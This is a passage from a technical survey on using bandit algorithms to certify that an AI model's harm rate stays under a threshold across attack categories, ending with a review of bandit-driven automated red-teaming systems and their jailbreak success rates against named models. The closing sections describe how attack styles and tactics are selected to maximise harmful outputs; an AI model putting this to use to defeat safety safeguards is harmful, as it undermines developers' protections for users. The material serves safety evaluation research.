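Even so, the match is unusual for a fixed budget. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) shows that, when searching for the single best arm, a learner that doesn't know the problem's difficulty loses a factor of about ln K in the exponent. In a thresholding problem, the learner knows the threshold, so it can estimate each arm's gap without first finding the best arm.

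### Why the bound needs 66 million attempts

With R = ½ and H = 390,625, the upper bound in the running example becomes

exp(−T/6,250,000 + 2 ln((ln T + 1) × 10)).

At 20,000 attempts, the upper bound is about 12,000, which is useless as a limit on a probability, and the lower bound is no more informative at about 10⁻¹³. The upper bound falls below 1 only after about 66 million attempts, and below 5% after about 84 million.

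APT may still perform well. The ideal split has an error of about 1% with 20,000 attempts, so the bound is very loose for that split. Much of the slack comes from the proof, which controls every running average at once and guarantees each arm only an eighth of its ideal share. In *Online Sign Identification* (2021), Ouhamma, Degenne and colleagues improved the constant in the exponent by a factor of eight for a slight variant of APT. Their bound becomes informative at about 16 million attempts.

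The sub-Gaussian assumption, like Hoeffding's inequality, also suits rare harms badly because R = ½ allows for results as variable as a fair coin's. Setting R² to the actual variance at a 1% harm rate would be wrong, because a single harmful output raises a low average much further than a normal distribution with that variance would allow. The smallest valid R² at that rate is about 0.107, which is still eleven times the variance.

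KL divergence describes such results better. A standard inequality, which *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) uses to relate the two measures of difficulty, is

2(p − q)² ≤ KL(p, q) ≤ (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)).

The two limits differ by a factor of 2 at q = 50%, so the squared gap is a good guide there. At q = 1% they differ by a factor of about 50, and the true value is closer to the upper limit.

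The ideal split also changes under KL divergence. Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, gives the exact rate at which the error of any fixed split falls as the budget grows. For a thresholding bandit, the best rate comes from shares proportional to 1/KL(τ, μᵢ), because KL(τ, μᵢ) determines how often an arm with mean μᵢ produces an observed mean as far away as τ. With fixed confidence, the order of the arguments is reversed, and *Dual-Directed Algorithm Design for Efficient Pure Exploration* (2023) measures the evidence about an arm as its share of pulls times KL(μᵢ, τ).

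| Shares in proportion to | Attempts in each 0.2% category | Attempts in the 0.8% category | Chance of at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2,000 | 2,000 | 19% |
| 1/Δ² (the split APT aims for) | 800 | 12,800 | 1.0% |
| 1/KL(τ, μ) | 456 | 15,896 | 2.5% |
| 1/KL(μ, τ) | 641 | 14,231 | 0.8% |

Degenne's split is the best for very large budgets, but here it does worst of the three uneven splits. It leaves each easy category with a 0.25% chance of a mistake, which adds up over nine categories, and the limiting rate ignores the number of categories. Still, all three uneven splits beat the even one by much more than they differ from each other, so squared gaps are a reasonable guide for dividing attempts, even though they estimate the error poorly.

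### Early harmful outputs

APT's first step is a more serious weakness when harms are rare. If the first attempt in a category is harmful, the category's observed rate is 100% and its index is 0.99. A category with no harmful outputs would need 9,801 attempts to reach the same index, so APT will not return to the category with the harmful output within the budget. It will report that category as above the threshold from one attempt.

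A harmful output on the second, third or fourth attempt has nearly the same effect. The category's index is then at least 0.48. Another category whose estimated rate is below the threshold needs at least 2,304 attempts to reach that index, so nine such categories would need more than 20,000 in total. In the running example, at least one of the ten categories will have a harmful output among its first four attempts in about 10% of runs. In nearly all of those runs, APT would place a category on the wrong side of the threshold, even though the model meets the standard.

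This mistake holds back a good model and does not cause a false release. Starting with, say, 300 attempts in each category easily prevents it. A 0.2% category would then need seven harmful outputs in 300 to reach the index of 0.226 at which the ideal split levels out, which has about a three in a million chance of happening. Replacing the index with Tᵢ × KL(μ̂ᵢ, τ) would also help, because a harmful first attempt would then count as much as 458 clean ones instead of 9,801. Locatelli and colleagues expect an upper bound in terms of KL divergence to require a more complicated algorithm and hold less generally.

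Random early results can also help an algorithm. In simulations by Ouhamma and colleagues, adaptive algorithms clearly outperformed the best fixed split, even when all the gaps were equal and that split was therefore even. They conjecture that noise sometimes moves an arm's estimate away from the threshold, which frees pulls for arms that are still in doubt. When a good category produces harmful outputs early, the same process works in the wrong direction.

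### Minimizing the number of mistakes

When one arm lies almost exactly on the threshold, every algorithm has a high chance of making at least one mistake, and a learner may prefer to get as many of the other arms right as possible. Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, therefore minimize the expected number of misplaced arms. Their motivating case is crowdsourced labelling, where a few ambiguous items should not use up the money for all the rest. Their algorithm, LSA (Logarithmic-Sample Algorithm), pulls the arm with the smallest value of

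α × TᵢΔ̂ᵢ² + ½ ln Tᵢ,

where α is a tuning constant. The logarithm grows with the number of pulls, so it steers the algorithm away from arms that have already had many.

Tao and colleagues derived this rule from the split that minimizes the sum of the Hoeffding limits when the learner knows the gaps. In the running example, that split would give 2,222 attempts to each easy category and none to the tenth. The tenth would receive attempts only if the budget exceeded about 195,000. LSA cannot skip an arm entirely, because it has to sample an arm to learn that it is hard. If its gap estimates were accurate and α were 1, it would give each easy category about 1,950 attempts and the tenth about 2,450, which is close to an even split.

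That is the wrong priority for a release decision, because a single failing category is enough to make the release wrong. Ouhamma and colleagues allow mistakes on different arms to have different weights, so a tester could give more weight to a category such as biological weapons. But wrongly passing that category would still count the same as wrongly failing it, because each arm has only one weight.

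A guarantee that an algorithm is "optimal up to constants" can be weak, because the constants can be very large. Ouhamma and colleagues calculate that the original analysis of LSA guaranteed that it would match the best fixed split only if it had about 16,000 times as many pulls. Their own analysis reduces the factor to 4.

### Shared features and ordered categories

APT learns about each arm only from that arm's own results. Attack categories often share features, such as the subject of the request, the language or the type of disguise, so results in one category might be informative about another. *LinearAPT* (Wu, Tsai and Lin, 2024) assumes that each arm has d known features and that its mean is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights that are the same for every arm. The algorithm estimates the weights by regression on the results from all arms, uses them to calculate each arm's mean,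 and chooses the next pull by APT's rule.

The resulting error bound does not grow with the number of arms, but its exponent is divided by d. In simulations with 20 arms, LinearAPT did better than APT with 5 features, but APT began to rival it with 20. The method is therefore most promising for a long list of attacks built from a few components, such as 20 subjects combined with 15 disguises. But a disguise may work unusually well on one subject. A weighted sum of separate effects would miss this interaction, and the category could look safe mainly because of results from other categories. A certificate based on this method would depend on the weighted-sum assumption, which is hard to check in categories with few attempts of their own.

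Knowing the order of the arms helps even more. In *Problem Dependent View on Structured Thresholding Bandit Problems*, Cheshire, Ménard and Carpentier (2021) study arms whose means increase in a known order. The learner then only has to find where the means cross the threshold, which is like a binary search with noisy answers. Up to constants, the error depends only on the smallest gap, as if there were a single arm. They prove a similar result for concave sequences of means, which can rise and then fall but have only one peak.

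In the running example, an ordering would replace H = 390,625 with 1/0.002² = 250,000. The reduction is modest because the tenth category already accounts for most of H. If all ten categories had rates of 0.8%, the reduction would be tenfold. Certification could use the ordering more directly. If the harm rate is known to rise with, for example, the number of turns in an attack, the tester needs to test only the longest version, since every shorter one has a lower rate. The order is hard to establish, however, because a longer attack can also give the model more chances to recognize it.

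Later research on ordered arms has other goals. Varude, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits*, look for a particular arm, such as the first one above the threshold, and measure the loss from pulling other arms during the search. They find that when the number of pulls is large, the unavoidable loss depends only on the arms next to the threshold.

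### Variance and delayed results

Algorithms that estimate variance can take advantage of the fact that rare harms vary less than coin flips. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2017), in *Asynchronous Parallel Empirical Variance Guided Algorithms for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, replace APT's measure of complexity with

Σ (σᵢ²/Δᵢ² + 1/Δᵢ),

where σᵢ² is the variance of arm i. In the running example this comes to about 3,890, a hundredth of H. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than this measure allows, apart from constants. For the 0.2% categories, most of the complexity comes from 1/Δᵢ. This term is necessary because a category that has produced no harmful outputs has an observed variance of zero, however few attempts it has had, and a rule based on variance alone would treat its rate as known exactly. The theorem leaves its constant unspecified. If the constant were 1, a 5% error would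 require about 64,000 attempts, which is over the budget but not absurdly so.

*Thresholding Bandits with Augmented UCB* (Mukherjee, Naveen and colleagues, 2017) introduces AugUCB, an algorithm that uses variance to stop testing arms as soon as it is clear which side of the threshold they are on. AugUCB outperformed APT in the paper's simulations, which had many arms and high variances above the threshold, but its published bound is much weaker in the running example. The next table shows how many attempts it takes for each bound to fall below 1.

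| Algorithm and analysis | Requires a known order | Attempts before the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|
| APT, Locatelli and colleagues | No | 66 million |
| APT variant, Ouhamma and colleagues | No | 16 million |
| Ordered arms, Cheshire and colleagues | Yes | 83 million |
| AugUCB, Mukherjee and colleagues | No | 19 billion |

The order of these figures reflects how the bounds were proved more than how well the algorithms perform. The bound for ordered arms is weaker than the original bound for APT, even though it assumes more about the problem. A tester choosing an algorithm for 20,000 attempts would learn more from simulating the candidates at harm rates near 1% than from comparing these bounds.

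All these algorithms wait for one result before choosing the next attempt, which is impractical for red teams because they run many attempts at once and human review of flagged outputs can take days. Zhong and colleagues partly count attempts whose results are still outstanding, so that the algorithm does not keep choosing the same category while it waits. They show that performance suffers little as long as outstanding results do not greatly outnumber observed ones. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) includes thresholding in its analysis of algorithms that choose their pulls in batches. Batches suit red-teaming because a tester could run several hundred attempts per category, have people check the flagged outputs, and then divide the next few thousand attempts among the categories.

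### Why an error bound is not a certificate

Even a tight error bound would not certify a model, because the bound depends on H, which depends on the unknown harm rates. The value of 390,625 for H came from assuming nine rates of 0.2% and one of 0.8%. A theorem about APT describes how often the algorithm errs on a problem with given gaps, but a certificate must limit false release for every model that fails the standard, including one that fails by a very small margin.

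Suppose the tenth category has a harm rate of exactly 1% instead of 0.8%. With ε = 0, its gap is zero, H is infinite, and the upper bound never falls below 1. APT would give this category most of the budget and then, about half the time, observe a rate under 1% and place it below the threshold. A developer who released the model whenever APT placed all ten categories below the threshold would therefore have nearly an even chance of releasing this failing model. A small error bound at 0.8% does not protect against this, because the developer cannot tell which of the two models they are testing.

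Estimating H from the results does not solve the problem. A category whose true rate is exactly 1% would have an observed rate of 0.8% or lower in about 22% of tests with 2,000 attempts, and the tester would then calculate a reassuring value of H for a model that fails.

A positive tolerance makes a guarantee possible in advance, because every gap is then at least ε and H cannot exceed K/ε², whatever the harm rates are. The tester must also lower the threshold given to the algorithm, because with τ = 1% and ε = 0.2 points, passing a category at 1.1% would not count as a mistake. With a threshold of 0.8% and the same tolerance, passing any category at 1% or more counts as a mistake. H is then at most 2.5 million, and Locatelli and colleagues' bound limits the chance of false release to 5% after about 550 million attempts.

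The deeper obstacle is that the learner has to classify every arm as above or below the threshold. Some mistakes are unavoidable near the threshold, and APT makes them in both directions. A release procedure can instead leave a category unresolved, which lets it keep one kind of mistake rare by accepting more of the other. The Clopper-Pearson test does this for a single category with a fixed number of attempts, but it seldom passes a category with a 0.8% harm rate.

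Fixed-confidence algorithms come closer to what a developer needs, because their error limit, as Degenne defines it, must hold on every problem. But the number of attempts they need still depends on the gaps and grows without bound as a harm rate approaches the threshold. A developer with 20,000 attempts would have to stop some runs early and report them as unresolved.

APT's index can still choose the next attempt while a separate test decides the verdict. That test's error limit must hold even when the number of attempts in a category depends on the results. The unmodified Clopper-Pearson test is unsuitable because it assumes no such dependence. Under APT, a failing category that starts with a long run of harmless responses looks far from the threshold, so it receives fewer of the further attempts that would have revealed the failure.

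## Testing whether any category exceeds the threshold

To decide whether to release a model, a developer only has to know whether any category has a harm rate at or above the threshold, not which categories do. A procedure designed for this question can stop as soon as it finds one failing category, even if it has not classified the other nine.

The literature gives this problem several names and often states it the other way round. *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier, 2018) tests whether the lowest of several means is below a threshold. That problem becomes this one if harmless responses score 1, harmful ones score 0, and the threshold is 99%. The rescoring leaves every KL divergence unchanged. *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification* (Jourdan and Réda, 2023) calls an arm "good" if its mean is above the threshold, so a good arm there is a failing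 category here. Degenne calls the problem "positivity". The results below are all restated in terms of harm.

### One failing category is enough

*A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem* (Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues, 2019) is motivated by medical diagnosis. Raman imaging can reveal cancer cells, but it takes 1 to 10 seconds per pixel, and an image typically has 10,000 to 40,000 pixels. Someone checking for cancer can stop at the first diseased spot but must check everywhere to rule cancer out.

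The tester releases a failing model only after wrongly clearing every category that exceeds the threshold. The tester can therefore allow a 5% chance of wrongly clearing each one and still keep the chance of false release to 5%, without dividing the 5% among the ten categories. At a 1% threshold, a category needs 299 clean attempts at the 5% level, but would need 528 at 0.5%. An error in any of the ten categories can wrongly fail a safe model, so if the developer also wants to limit that risk to 5%, the tester can allow only a 0.5% chance of wrongly failing each category.

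Tabata and colleagues use two thresholds. Their algorithm must detect any category at or above the upper one and must pass a model whose categories are all below the lower one. If the highest category falls between the two, either answer is acceptable. The algorithm drops a category once its upper confidence limit is below the upper threshold, and fails the model once any category's lower limit reaches the lower threshold. The confidence limits come from Hoeffding's inequality, so they are very wide for rare harms. With thresholds of 0.9% and 1%, clearing a single category with a 0.2% harm rate would take about 163,000 attempts.

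### The best plan depends on the answer

Kaufmann and colleagues derive the minimum average number of attempts for any procedure that gives the wrong answer at most 5% of the time. If the model is safe, the minimum is

2.65 × Σ 1/KL(μᵢ, τ),

where the sum runs over all the categories. If the model has a failing category, the minimum is

2.65 / KL(μ_max, τ),

where μ_max is the highest harm rate. The factor of 2.65 is KL(5%, 95%). The first formula is a sum because evidence about one category comes only from attempts in that category, and the tester has to rule out the possibility that each one is at the threshold. In the second, evidence from the worst category is sufficient by itself.

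The formulas also imply different ways of dividing the attempts. For a failing model, it is best to attack only the worst category. For a safe one, each category should get attempts in proportion to 1/KL(μᵢ, τ). In the running example, this gives the split already calculated, with about 14,200 attempts for the 0.8% category and 640 for each of the others.

The minimum for the running example is about 17,200 attempts, which is within the budget. It falls to about 12,400 if the developer accepts an 80% chance of passing this model and keeps the 5% limit on false release. If the tenth category had a harm rate of 2% instead of 0.8%, the minimum would be about 680.

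These shares work badly if they are fixed in advance. A category with 640 attempts passes the Clopper-Pearson test only if it has at most two harmful outputs. A category with a 0.2% harm rate passes 86% of the time, and all nine pass only 26% of the time. Including the tenth category, the model passes in about 21% of tests, barely more often than with an even split. An adaptive tester can do better by moving attempts from categories that have already passed to a category with an unlucky start.

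Adaptive sampling helps less when the categories are alike, because the ideal split of samples is then close to even. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives an example from the related problem of estimating summary measures of a model's behaviour over many prompts. On benchmarks of agentic tasks, its best adaptive method needed 43–44% fewer responses than even sampling. The method had little advantage on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, because the model treated nearly all of them the same way.

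### Murphy sampling

The tester doesn't know at the start whether the model is safe, and so which plan to follow. Kaufmann and colleagues show that two natural rules each work in only one case. Attacking the category with the highest upper confidence limit is optimal for safe models, but makes too many attempts on the other categories when one is failing. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each category's harm rate, draws one rate from each, and attacks the category with the highest draw. It soon concentrates on the worst category, which is right only if that category is failing.

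Murphy sampling makes one change to Thompson sampling. If every drawn rate is below the threshold, the tester redraws the full set until at least one is above it. The tester then attacks the category with the highest draw. In effect, the tester always assumes that the model fails and looks for the category most likely to be responsible.

If a category is failing, the tester soon has few draws to discard, and the rule becomes ordinary Thompson sampling. If the model is safe, the surviving draws usually have only one category above the threshold, most often the one with the least evidence that it is safe. Suppose one category has had 500 clean attempts and another 200, and that all harm rates were equally plausible beforehand. The probability of a harm rate of 1% or more is then about 0.7% for the first and 13% for the second, so Murphy sampling chooses the second more than 20 times as often.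 Repeating this evens out the evidence across categories, and Kaufmann and colleagues prove that each category's share of attempts converges to the ideal share for both safe and failing models.

The proof concerns the long run, and the experiments used normally distributed results with a variance of 1, not rare harms. Murphy sampling beat the confidence-limit rule when there was a failing arm and roughly matched it when there was none, while Thompson sampling did very badly when there was none. Murphy sampling becomes slower to compute as the evidence of safety grows, because it must discard more draws, but in the experiments testing ended before this became a problem.

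Any sampling rule has to find the worst category before it can focus on it. Kaufmann and colleagues try to measure how many attempts this search takes, using a lower bound on the number that every category must receive. With ten categories, however, the bound is positive only for error limits below 0.05%, so it is uninformative at 5%.

### When to stop

Murphy sampling only chooses the next attempt. Kaufmann and colleagues propose a separate rule for the verdict, which fails the model once one category's lower confidence limit is above the threshold and passes it once every category's upper limit is below the threshold. They make the limits wide enough to hold simultaneously at all times, so the error guarantee applies under any sampling rule. This solves the problem that ruled out combining the Clopper-Pearson test with APT.

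But the guarantee raises the number of clean attempts a category needs to pass from 299 to about 1,800 under their formula. If the observed rates matched the true ones, passing the running example would take about 124,000 attempts, seven times the theoretical minimum. Kaufmann and colleagues saw no errors in their experiments and concluded that their limits are still quite conservative.

They also found that a tester can fail a model sooner by pooling the results of several categories that look harmful but don't have enough evidence individually. If the pooled harm rate is above 1%, at least one category must be above 1%, even if the tester can't tell which. The tester can't use pooling to pass a model, because the average can be below 1% even when one category is above it.

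### APGAI

Jourdan and Réda designed their algorithm, APGAI (Anytime Parameter-free Good Arm Identification), for testers who may have to stop at any time. In terms of harm, it works as follows:

1. Make one attempt in each category.
2. If no category has an observed harm rate above the threshold, the current verdict is "pass". Attack the category with the smallest value of √Nᵢ × (τ − μ̂ᵢ), where Nᵢ is its number of attempts and μ̂ᵢ its observed harm rate.
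3. Otherwise the current verdict is "fail". Attack the category with the largest value of √Nᵢ × (μ̂ᵢ − τ).
4. Repeat from step 2 until testing ends.

While every category looks safe, APGAI makes the same choices as APT. Once a category looks harmful, APGAI attacks it again, whereas APT tends to avoid it. This largely removes APT's weakness with early harmful outputs. If the first attempt in a category produces a harmful output, APGAI keeps attacking that category, and if the next 99 attempts produce no harmful output, the observed rate falls to 1% and the verdict returns to "pass".

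The same persistence can waste attempts when a model has several failing categories. If one category has a harm rate of 1.1% and another 5%, APGAI may spend a long time on the first, although it would be much easier to prove that the second exceeds the threshold. Jourdan and Réda observed a few very long runs of this kind and found that occasionally forcing the algorithm to try other arms prevented them.

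Their bound on the probability of a wrong verdict holds for any number of attempts T chosen without looking at the results. For yes/no outcomes it is

3.84 × K × (ln T + 2) × √x × e^(−x),

where H is the sum of the inverse squared gaps, as in the analysis of APT. For large T, x is close to T/(4.5H) if the model is safe and T/H if it has a failing category. In the running example, the bound falls below 1 after about 13 million attempts. That is slightly better than the best bound for APT but equally useless for a budget of 20,000.

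Jourdan and Réda conclude that APGAI has better guarantees than even sampling when no arm is above the threshold. With ten categories, this is true only if the hardest accounts for more than 90% of H. In the running example, it accounts for 64%. The next table gives the C for which each guaranteed error shrinks like e^(−T/C), so a smaller C is better.

| Model | APGAI | Even split |
|---|---|---|
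| Nine categories at 0.2%, one at 0.8% (safe) | 1.76 million | 1.25 million |
| Nine categories at 0.2%, one at 2% (failing) | 151,000 | 100,000 |

The guarantees favour the even split in both rows, but they are too loose to show which method performs better. For the safe model, Degenne's exact formula for fixed splits gives about 43,000 attempts with an even split and 5,400 with the best split, so a tester who knew the harm rates would need only an eighth as many attempts. APGAI did better in Jourdan and Réda's simulations than its guarantee suggests, beating even sampling in most of them and matching it in the rest. One simulation was based on real data about 18 possible stem-cell treatments for brain damage in premature infants, with budgets of up to 200 samples. None of the reported tests involved a threshold near 1%.

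### A limit on what adaptive sampling can gain

Degenne compares fixed-budget algorithms with an ideal tester who knows the harm rates and chooses the best fixed split for them. The paper proves that for any algorithm, however adaptive, there are models on which it needs close to K times as many attempts as the ideal tester to reach the same very small error. An even split never needs more than K times as many, so no algorithm beats it by this worst-case measure.

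The proof starts with a safe model in which all K categories have the same harm rate s. The average shares of attempts add up to 100%, so at least one category gets no more than 1/K of them. Now raise that category's rate to b, which is above the threshold. Only attempts in that category can reveal the change, and the chance that they look as they would have in the safe model is roughly e^(−(T/K) × KL(s, b)). An algorithm that reliably passes the safe model will therefore pass the failing one at least about that often. The ideal tester would put almost every attempt into the failing category and make a mistake with probability of about e^(−T × KL(τ, b)). The algorithm therefore needs more attempts than the ideal tester by a factor of at least

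K × KL(τ, b) / KL(s, b).

This factor approaches K only when the safe categories are just under the threshold or the failing one produces harm almost every time. The table shows its value for ten categories when the safe ones have harm rates of 0.2%.

| Harm rate of the failing category | Minimum factor |
|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.3 |
| 1.5% | 1.1 |
| 2% | 2.3 |
| 5% | 5.8 |
| 50% | 9.4 |

A factor below 1 imposes no restriction, so the result is strongest for failing categories that are easy to detect anyway. With an even split of 20,000 attempts, a category with a harm rate of 2% would have an observed rate below 1% only about once in 6,000 tests, so efficiency matters little there. False release is much more likely when the failing category's harm rate is barely above 1%, but for safe rates of 0.2% the argument gives no useful limit in that range. The theorem also describes only how fast errors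 shrink as the budget grows indefinitely, so it doesn't show how large they are at 20,000 attempts.

Degenne's theorem is consistent with the claim that adaptive sampling helps because, as Jourdan and Réda point out, the two results concern different models. APGAI's advantage is proved for safe models, where a mistake means holding back a model that meets the standard. Degenne's worst cases all have a failing category, where a mistake is a false release. The proven gains from adaptive sampling therefore reduce the less serious error. For false release, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement over an even split on every failing model. Jourdan and Réda describe finding an algorithm with near-ideal guarantees in both cases as an open problem.

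### Allowing an inconclusive result

The ideal tester in Degenne's comparison knows which category is failing, which no real tester does. A developer might reasonably compare procedures instead by how low the chance of false release can be when the procedure must still pass safe models most of the time.

Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2019), in *Fixed-horizon Active Hypothesis Testing*, study this version of the problem, in which the tester has a fixed number of experiments, chooses each one based on earlier results, and can declare the outcome inconclusive. The goal is to minimize the chance of declaring a faulty system fault-free, while keeping the chance of clearing a fault-free system at or above a set minimum. They derive the best achievable error rate for large budgets and give adaptive rules that attain it.

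By this standard, the best plan is the one suited to a safe model, because the tester issues a pass only when the results look safe. Suppose a model has the harm rates of the running example, except that one category is at the threshold. If the tester divides attempts in the proportions ideal for the safe version, the chance of false release shrinks about seven times as fast as with an even split, which gives too few attempts to the 0.8% category. This is consistent with Degenne, because the comparison is with an even split, not with a tester who already knows where the fault is.

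Kartik and colleagues assume a finite list of possibilities, each with known probabilities for every result, so a developer would have to specify a safe model's exact harm rates in advance, which is unrealistic. Murphy sampling estimates the rates during testing, but its guarantees are for fixed confidence.

### Fixed confidence and fixed budget

With fixed confidence, theory has largely solved the problem for very small error limits. Degenne and Koolen's *Pure Exploration with Multiple Correct Answers* (2019) introduces Sticky Track-and-Stop, an algorithm for problems with more than one right answer, such as naming any one of several failing categories. It lists the possible answers in an arbitrary order, works on the first one that the results have not ruled out, and switches only when the results rule that one out. Its average number of attempts approaches the theoretical minimum as the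 error limit approaches zero. Jourdan and Réda found that its performance in practice depends heavily on the order of the list. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli's *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of (Sticky) Track-and-Stop* (2025) gives the first guarantees for this algorithm that do not require the error limit to approach zero.

The two settings differ because fixed-confidence procedures are usually judged by their average number of attempts. A failing category sometimes begins with a long run of attempts that produce no harm. A fixed-confidence procedure can keep testing until the category's true harm rate becomes clear, and these runs are rare enough to add little to the average number of attempts. A tester with a fixed budget may run out of attempts first, so the error probability depends on how often these runs occur.

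*Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (Goldberger, 2026) proves a similar impossibility result for finding the single best of three or more arms. Degenne's earlier proof for normally distributed arms required at least 380 billion arms. With ten normally distributed arms, Goldberger's bound implies that every algorithm sometimes needs at least 1.8 times as many pulls as the ideal fixed split. This penalty is much smaller than the factor of ten for detecting a failing category.

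*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. It shows how to convert any suitable fixed-confidence algorithm into a fixed-budget one, with a loss of logarithmic factors. The converted algorithm divides the budget into equal parts and runs the original once in each, starting with the strictest error limit and relaxing it each time. It accepts the answer from the first run that finishes. The proof requires a limit on how often the original algorithm runs long, not just on its average running time. Balagopalan and colleagues state that their result does not provide a fixed-budget algorithm with the best possible error rate on every problem, so it is consistent with Degenne's result. It applies only to finding the best arm.

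The logarithmic factors would also matter at this scale. For ten arms and 20,000 attempts, the recommended settings give ten separate runs of 2,000 attempts each, with no results shared between them. Even the theoretical minimum for the running example is far more than 2,000 attempts.

A developer who can report a model as unresolved doesn't need the conversion. They can run a fixed-confidence procedure with a 5% error limit and stop it when the budget runs out. Balagopalan and colleagues consider a similar procedure in a warm-up argument, but theirs guesses when the budget runs out, so its error includes both wrong answers and unfinished runs. If unfinished runs count as unresolved instead, they cannot cause a false release, and the 5% limit holds whatever the true harm rates are. However, many safe models may go unresolved, and with Kaufmann and colleagues' stopping rule the model in the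 running example almost always would.

When a model fails, the tester needs fewer attacks to reach a verdict and has largely the same interests as an attacker. Cho, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Maximization for Pure Exploration*, show that, in the worst case and for very small error limits, the fastest way to prove that some arm is above a threshold is to sample as if trying to collect the largest reward. In red-teaming, the reward is a harmful output, so the tester should mostly repeat whichever kind of attack has worked best so far.

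## Bandits that search for successful attacks

Most red-teaming systems that use bandits treat each harmful output as a reward and try to collect as many as possible, so they repeat whatever has worked best. Their designers usually want to find weaknesses quickly or gather successful attacks for safety training, and are rarely trying to certify a model. A certificate requires enough attempts in every category, including those where attacks seem to fail.

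These systems choose the next arm by one of three standard rules: Thompson sampling (the basis of Murphy sampling), ε-greedy, or UCB (upper confidence bound). ε-greedy picks a random arm with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the highest success rate so far. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's success rate, larger for arms with fewer attempts, and picks the arm with the highest total.

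### Styles, strategies and combinations as arms

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trains ten versions of a small language model to write attacks, each in a different style. Each style is an arm, and either UCB or ε-greedy chooses which to use next. The reward is 1 if a safety classifier labels the target's response unsafe. Against Llama 2 7B, the UCB version succeeded on 33.7% of harmful requests with one attempt each and on 99.0% with ten. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 46.1% with ten.

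The increase in success rate from one attempt to ten doesn't require any learning, because ten independent attempts that each work 33.7% of the time would succeed at least once on 98% of requests. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B that isolates the bandit's effect, trained attackers using randomly chosen styles succeeded on 55.8% of first attempts, and the bandit raised this to 58.7%. If this test used the same 104 requests as the main experiment, as the percentages suggest, the difference is three requests. The bandit helped more when the attackers had no special training, raising success from 38.5% to 50.9%. All these figures are probably too high, because any response without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success.

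Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose a model's weaknesses. But on GPT-3.5-turbo, their UCB rule used one style for 34.7% of its attempts, while their ε-greedy rule used that style for 5.7% and another for 71.3%. The choices evidently depend on the rule and on early luck as well as on the model.

*RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest between teams that attack coding assistants and teams that defend them. The arms are seven multi-turn attack strategies, and the reward is an automated judge's verdict on the conversation. In simulations, a probing stage first split 200 conversations equally among the strategies. Each rule then had 200 more to allocate, and the baseline continued the equal split.

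Changing only how attempts were divided among strategies raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 from 29% with equal turns to 70.5% with Thompson sampling. Against Llama 3.1 8B, where most strategies worked often, Thompson sampling raised the rate from 78% to 84%, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 conversations per method.

Horal and colleagues chose judges that raised few false alarms, even if they missed some harmful outputs, because false alarms mislead the planner. A bandit returns to whatever the judge flags, so if the judge often flags one kind of harmless response, the bandit will produce more of it.

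*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) describes a system with far more arms. Each arm pairs one of 50,500 harmful requests with one of 13,311 tactics, which gives about 672 million combinations. That is too many to try, so a small neural network uses the results of similar combinations to predict how well an untried one will work. At each step, the system draws 500 combinations at random and scores them with a form of Thompson sampling. An attacker model then writes an attack from the combination with the highest score. A safety classifier's verdict on the target model's response is the reward used to update the network.

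The main baseline is WildTeaming, an earlier system that combines requests and tactics at random. In 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B, random combination succeeded 8.8% of the time. The bandit succeeded 15.5% of the time when set to favour exploration and 45.0% when set to favour attacks like those that had already worked. The second setting produced five times as many successes as random combination, but they covered only 22% more distinct requests (1,052 versus 864).

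Zymet and colleagues also report that, with up to 150 attempts per request, they succeeded against the same model on 93.4% of the requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark. If every request were equally difficult, a success rate of 1.8% per attempt would be enough to reach 93.4%.

### How much feedback adds to a good fixed order

Equal turns and random choice are weak baselines, because a tester often knows from earlier models which attacks tend to work. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) compares Thompson sampling with a stronger baseline. The arms are 30 published attacks, and the reward is 1 if an attack succeeds. For each harmful request, the tester tries up to five attacks and stops at the first success. The baseline always tries the attacks in the same order, ranked by success rate on 50 other requests. Thompson sampling starts from those success rates and updates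 them after each request.

| Target | First attempt, fixed order | First attempt, Thompson | Within five, fixed order | Within five, Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.0% | 86.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59.0% | 49.8% | 90.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0% | 43.2% | 77.0% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.2, defence that reconstructs the request's intent | 12.0% | 25.4% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
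| GPT-5.2, defence that checks for consistency | 27.0% | 26.2% | 51.0% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.2, defence that detects harmful content | 3.0% | 5.4% | 19.0% | 25.4% |

Feedback made the search worse on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma-4-26B, where the fixed order was already good. On GPT-5.2 without a defence, it improved success on the first attempt but made almost no difference to success within five attempts. The ranking mattered much more than feedback. A random order succeeded within five attempts on only 19% of requests to undefended GPT-5.2, compared with 77% for the ranked order. Thompson sampling without the ranking reached 64%, so feedback can make up for much of a missing ranking but adds little when the ranking is available.

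The losses probably come partly from the low weight Thompson sampling gave to the past results. It counted results from 50 requests as only five attempts, so random draws and a few early results could easily displace a good order. A higher weight would preserve a good order but make a bad one slower to correct.

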